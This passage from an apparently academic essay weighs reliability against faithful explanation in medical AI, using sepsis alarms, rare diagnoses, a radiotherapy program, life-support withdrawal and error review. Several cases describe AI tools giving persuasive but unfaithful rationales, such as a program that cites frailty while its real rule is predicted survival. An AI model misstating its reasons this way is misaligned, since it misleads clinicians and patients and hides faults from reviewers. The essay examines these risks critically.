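A list of inputs would still help, because the model uses the drugs and procedures a patient has already received, so an alarm may partly reflect what the doctor already suspects. Dutta and colleagues tested this by discarding every score that came after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Discarding scores that came after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference, so the evidence is mixed. Still, a doctor who has just ordered a lactate test shouldn't treat the alarm as independent confirmation of sepsis.

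A false reason could make the alarm too easy to dismiss. If the screen gives a fast heart rate as the reason and the nurse finds a loose sensor, she may silence an alarm that a falling platelet count actually set off. One nurse told Rahman and colleagues that she would probably take an alarm seriously even if its explanation wasn't very good, and look for the cause herself. Hospitals could make that the rule by requiring the same bedside examination whatever reason appears on the screen.

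Neither validation study tested whether the alarm saves lives. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a different system, TREWS, in which adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That study did not randomize prompt confirmation, so the patients who received it may have differed in other ways.

### A rare diagnosis from a language model

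Suppose a 29-year-old woman comes to hospital for the third time with severe abdominal pain. Her scan is normal, her blood sodium is low and she is confused. A language model suggests acute intermittent porphyria, an inherited disorder in which toxic substances build up and affect the nerves.

Nobody can validate this output well. If one person in 100,000 has attacks of the disease, a hospital system with a million patients will have about ten such patients, too few to show how often the model's suggestion is right.

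But the doctor can check the suggestion with a laboratory urine test, because porphobilinogen in the urine rises far above normal during an attack. The result doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the suggestion. The treatment threshold formula, H / (H + B), also applies to tests. If a needless urine test does 1 unit of harm and finding the disease brings 500 units of benefit, the test is worthwhile at any probability above 1/501, or about 0.2%. Even if such suggestions were right only once in 50 times, the doctor should order the test.

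A persuasive rationale could stop the doctor from looking for other causes. Even if the rationale links every symptom to porphyria, the pain could come from something more common and more urgent, such as a twisted ovary. The model should list the conditions the doctor still has to exclude and the test result that would rule out porphyria. The doctor should also open any references, because Ahmed and colleagues found many irrelevant ones.

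Some rare diseases have no decisive test, so doctors recognise them from a pattern of findings. Treatment may mean months of drugs that suppress the immune system, and the evidence a general doctor can check isn't enough to justify it. Having a specialist examine the patient before reading the model's rationale is a better safeguard than asking the model for a longer rationale.

### A cancer treatment that departs from guidelines

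Suppose a woman has cancer that has spread to her hip. Guidelines recommend offering a short course of radiotherapy for the pain, but a program advises against it. Its stated reason is that she is too frail for the side effects. In fact, the program predicts that she will die within six months, and its designers reserved radiotherapy for patients predicted to live longer.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a similar rule can harm patients even when the model is accurate. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre predicts survival from the speed of tumour growth and gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people who would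 benefit most.

Invented numbers show why the usual monitoring can miss this:

| Patients | Alive at six months when everyone has radiotherapy | Alive at six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

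A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent patients. The retrained model would correctly predict 20%, and withholding radiotherapy would look even more reasonable.

A useful model can lose calibration too. If doctors give preventive drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people will have one than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two groups of patients and one treatment, that a model which stays well calibrated after doctors start using it can't have changed anyone's outcome. This is a serious problem for the view that calibrated output is enough. When a prediction determines treatment, reliabilists need a trial of the treatment rule. If a trial showed that patients did better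 when their treatment followed the program's departures from guidelines, doctors would have a good reason to follow those departures, even without an explanation.

No such trial supports the advice about this woman's hip. Her values also matter, because she wants relief from pain and the program counts only survival. Doctors who depart from a guideline usually have to justify doing so to the patient and colleagues, too. If the oncologist knew the program's real reason, she could object that expected survival is the wrong test for pain relief, and that a fast-growing tumour may respond well. The false reason leads her to assess the patient's frailty, which can't change the recommendation.

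This decision therefore needs a faithful rationale and a plain statement of the program's goal. If the developer can't provide them, the specialists should plan the woman's treatment from the guideline and her record, without using the program.

### Withdrawal of life support

Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If the doctors expect severe brain damage, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then usually dies, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

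Suppose 100 comatose patients have the same test results. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80, who all die, and 4 of the other 20 recover. The records show a 4% recovery rate, and a model that predicts 4% for such patients is perfectly calibrated. But if the two groups were equally ill, about 20% of all the patients would have recovered with continued treatment. The true recovery rate with continued treatment is probably between 4% and 20%, because doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, mentions actual patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation.

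Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and who continued to receive life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome (moderate disability at worst). The proportion is probably lower among comatose patients in general, because the study excluded 39 people who had worse test results and whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early.

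Single tests could be badly wrong in the first week. Of the 29 patients who had their eye reflexes tested and went on to do well, 5 had missing reflexes, which wrongly pointed to a poor outcome. One patient had both missing reflexes and a very abnormal recording of brain activity, but neither sign remained in the second week, and the patient recovered well. By day 14, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable results, and none of them had a good outcome. With only 16 patients, a true recovery rate of 17% would produce no recoveries about one time in 20. Larger Korean and Italian studies also found no false predictions when two tests agreed.

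These tests give doctors evidence they can check, and Resuscitation Council UK recommends combining several kinds. But they leave many patients' prospects unclear. Of 53 patients with no unfavourable results in the first week, 29 still had a poor outcome. Doctors would be most tempted to rely on an opaque model for patients like these.

A reliabilist would say that accuracy matters most when a mistake can kill. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients who would recover with continued treatment, doctors using current tests wrongly predict a poor outcome for 20 and an opaque model does so for only 5. Refusing to use the model until its predictions can be explained could lead to up to 15 more deaths. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to this argument in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. They say that greater accuracy can sometimes outweigh a lack of transparency,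 and that doctors can't always explain their own judgements either.

Someone who wants the model's actual reasons would ask how we know the figure is 5. A model trained where withdrawal is common may have learned which patients doctors stopped treating. It might predict death for people with no visitors because, in the training data, nobody had asked for such patients' treatment to continue. A rationale that cited only the brain scan would hide this. The reliabilist can reply that developers should test the model where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. That would be much better evidence, though care and patients differ between countries.

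The family is also owed reasons it can contest. Prince and colleagues point out that disputes often arise because doctors haven't been open about whether more treatment would fail or would cost too much. They add that no model can decide how small a chance of recovery is too small, since that is a value judgement. A family that hears only "the computer gives him 2%" can't tell whether it is disputing a fact, a budget or a judgement about what makes life worth living.

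Hospitals can get a second judgment by separating the prediction from the decision. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial in cardiac arrest patients, has an outside physician predict the patient's outcome without knowing which treatment the patient received. The physician makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. A hospital could ask such a physician to make the prediction without seeing the AI's estimate. Another group should then consider the patient's wishes. The specialist team in *Outcomes and Decision-Making Following Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Within a Multidisciplinary Neuroprognostication Pathway* considers them alongside the test results.

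The hardest case is a patient whose tests are inconclusive and to whom a well-validated but opaque model gives a 2% chance of recovery. Waiting seems safer, because doctors can withdraw treatment later but can't undo a death. But waiting can also do harm. A year after their cardiac arrests, 25 of the German patients were alive with serious disabilities that some of them might not have accepted. The reliabilist can also object that doctors who always wait ignore the model where it could help most. Better validation would narrow this disagreement, but it wouldn't settle whether an estimate that nobody can explain is enough to justify ending treatment.

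### Reviewing a harmful error

Suppose the doctor treating the man on apixaban followed the language model's advice to stop the drug, and the man had a stroke. A hospital committee reads the saved rationale, which cites his stomach bleed in 2023. It concludes that the doctor gave the bleed too much weight and recommends a training session on bleeding risk. Nobody finds the line about brain surgery that a clerk pasted from another patient's record, so the same thing can happen again.

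The harm has already happened, so a reliable output can no longer help this patient. The committee has to find out what produced the advice, and it has weeks to investigate. Asking the model would only produce another rationale.

It can run the model again on the record as it stood that day. Answers vary even when nothing changes, so it should run each version many times:

| Version of the record | Runs out of 50 that advised stopping apixaban |
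|---|---|
| Original | 46 |
| Without the stomach bleed | 45 |
| Without the pasted line | 4 |

If the results looked like these invented ones, the committee would know where to look. But the hospital can run the test only if it kept the exact input, the model's settings and the text the doctor saw, and can still run the same version of the model. Developers often replace commercial models, so hospitals should secure access to old versions when they buy the software.

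The committee should also check whether errors have become more common. A reliabilist might object that this check is enough, because one error reveals little about a system that is right 95% of the time. But a rare fault may not noticeably change the overall error rate, and the committee can't search for similar cases until it knows what they have in common.

The true cause also affects who is responsible. It seems unfair to Hildt to hold clinicians accountable for harm that results from opaque AI output. Here the doctor made a mistake by not comparing the risk of a stroke with the risk of a bleed, but the clerk and whoever allowed unchecked text into the record also made mistakes. Anyone who believed the false rationale would blame only the doctor.

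### The five decisions compared

| Decision | What it needs | Why | What a persuasive but unfaithful rationale would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a sepsis alarm | Locally validated output and a list of inputs | Performance varies between hospitals, and a nurse can examine the patient at once | Lead staff to dismiss a correct alarm after disproving a reason that didn't matter |
| Considering a rare diagnosis | Checkable evidence and a decisive test, or a specialist's independent opinion | There are too few cases for validation, but a test can settle the question | Stop the search for commoner or more urgent causes |
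| Departing from cancer guidelines | A trial of the treatment rule, a stated goal and a faithful rationale | Predicting survival doesn't show who benefits, and the patient's aims matter | Hide the real rule and send doctors to investigate the wrong obstacle |
| Withdrawing life support | Validation in patients who stayed on treatment, repeated tests and the patient's wishes; whether it also needs a faithful rationale is disputed | Withdrawal hides wrong predictions, and the family is owed grounds | Make a pattern of past withdrawals look like a medical fact |
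| Reviewing a harmful error | A faithful account, based on rerunning the model | Other patients may face the same fault | Blame the wrong cause and leave the fault in place |

### Hildt's four cases

In a case-based study, Hildt also concludes that the need for explanations depends on the tool and its use. She compares four tools on seven themes, including accuracy, automation bias and patients' values. She starts with the tools and the explanations they offer, so her answers sometimes differ from those reached by starting with the decision.

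Hildt thinks it's worth testing whether explanations would make dispatchers more willing to follow alerts from the Danish software that listens to emergency calls. Applying the five questions suggests that dispatchers instead need fewer false alarms and a tested rule for responding to alerts. A dispatcher has seconds to act and can't examine the patient, so an explanation would mostly affect how persuasive the alert was.

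Hildt considers explanations central when software helps to diagnose early Alzheimer's disease, because patients will want to know the basis for such serious news. Patients are owed an explanation, but memory tests and a specialist's reading of the scan would provide it better than a map of what a network may have used. Hildt's summary table also gives patients' values no role in this case. Yet some people would rather not learn early about a disease that doctors can't cure, so their values should affect whether anyone runs the software.

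There is more agreement about a British tool that helps diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults. It combines a model trained on patients' records with rules based on national guidance and interviews with one experienced clinician. If the model and the rules disagree, or the rules find signs of several overlapping conditions, the patient sees a senior psychiatrist. Hildt values the rules because clinicians can check them. The referral is at least as important because it provides a second judgment in doubtful cases. But the model and the rules aren't fully independent, since both rely on questionnaires and interviews and could be wrong if a patient misremembers childhood symptoms.

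The fourth tool is the experimental model of moral decision-making, which recommends whether to start, continue or stop treatment. Hildt values its openness about ethical concepts, but she doubts that doctors and patients need it. To enter a patient's wishes properly, a doctor would have to talk with the patient at length, and the software would then have little to add. The question about values leads to the same conclusion, that doctor and patient should decide without it.

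None of Hildt's four cases involves investigating an error. She suggests that people may need fewer explanations once a tool has proved reliable and become routine, and the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed expected much the same. That is plausible for a sepsis alarm, but it doesn't hold for error reviews, because the longer a hospital uses a faulty system, the more patients the fault can affect.
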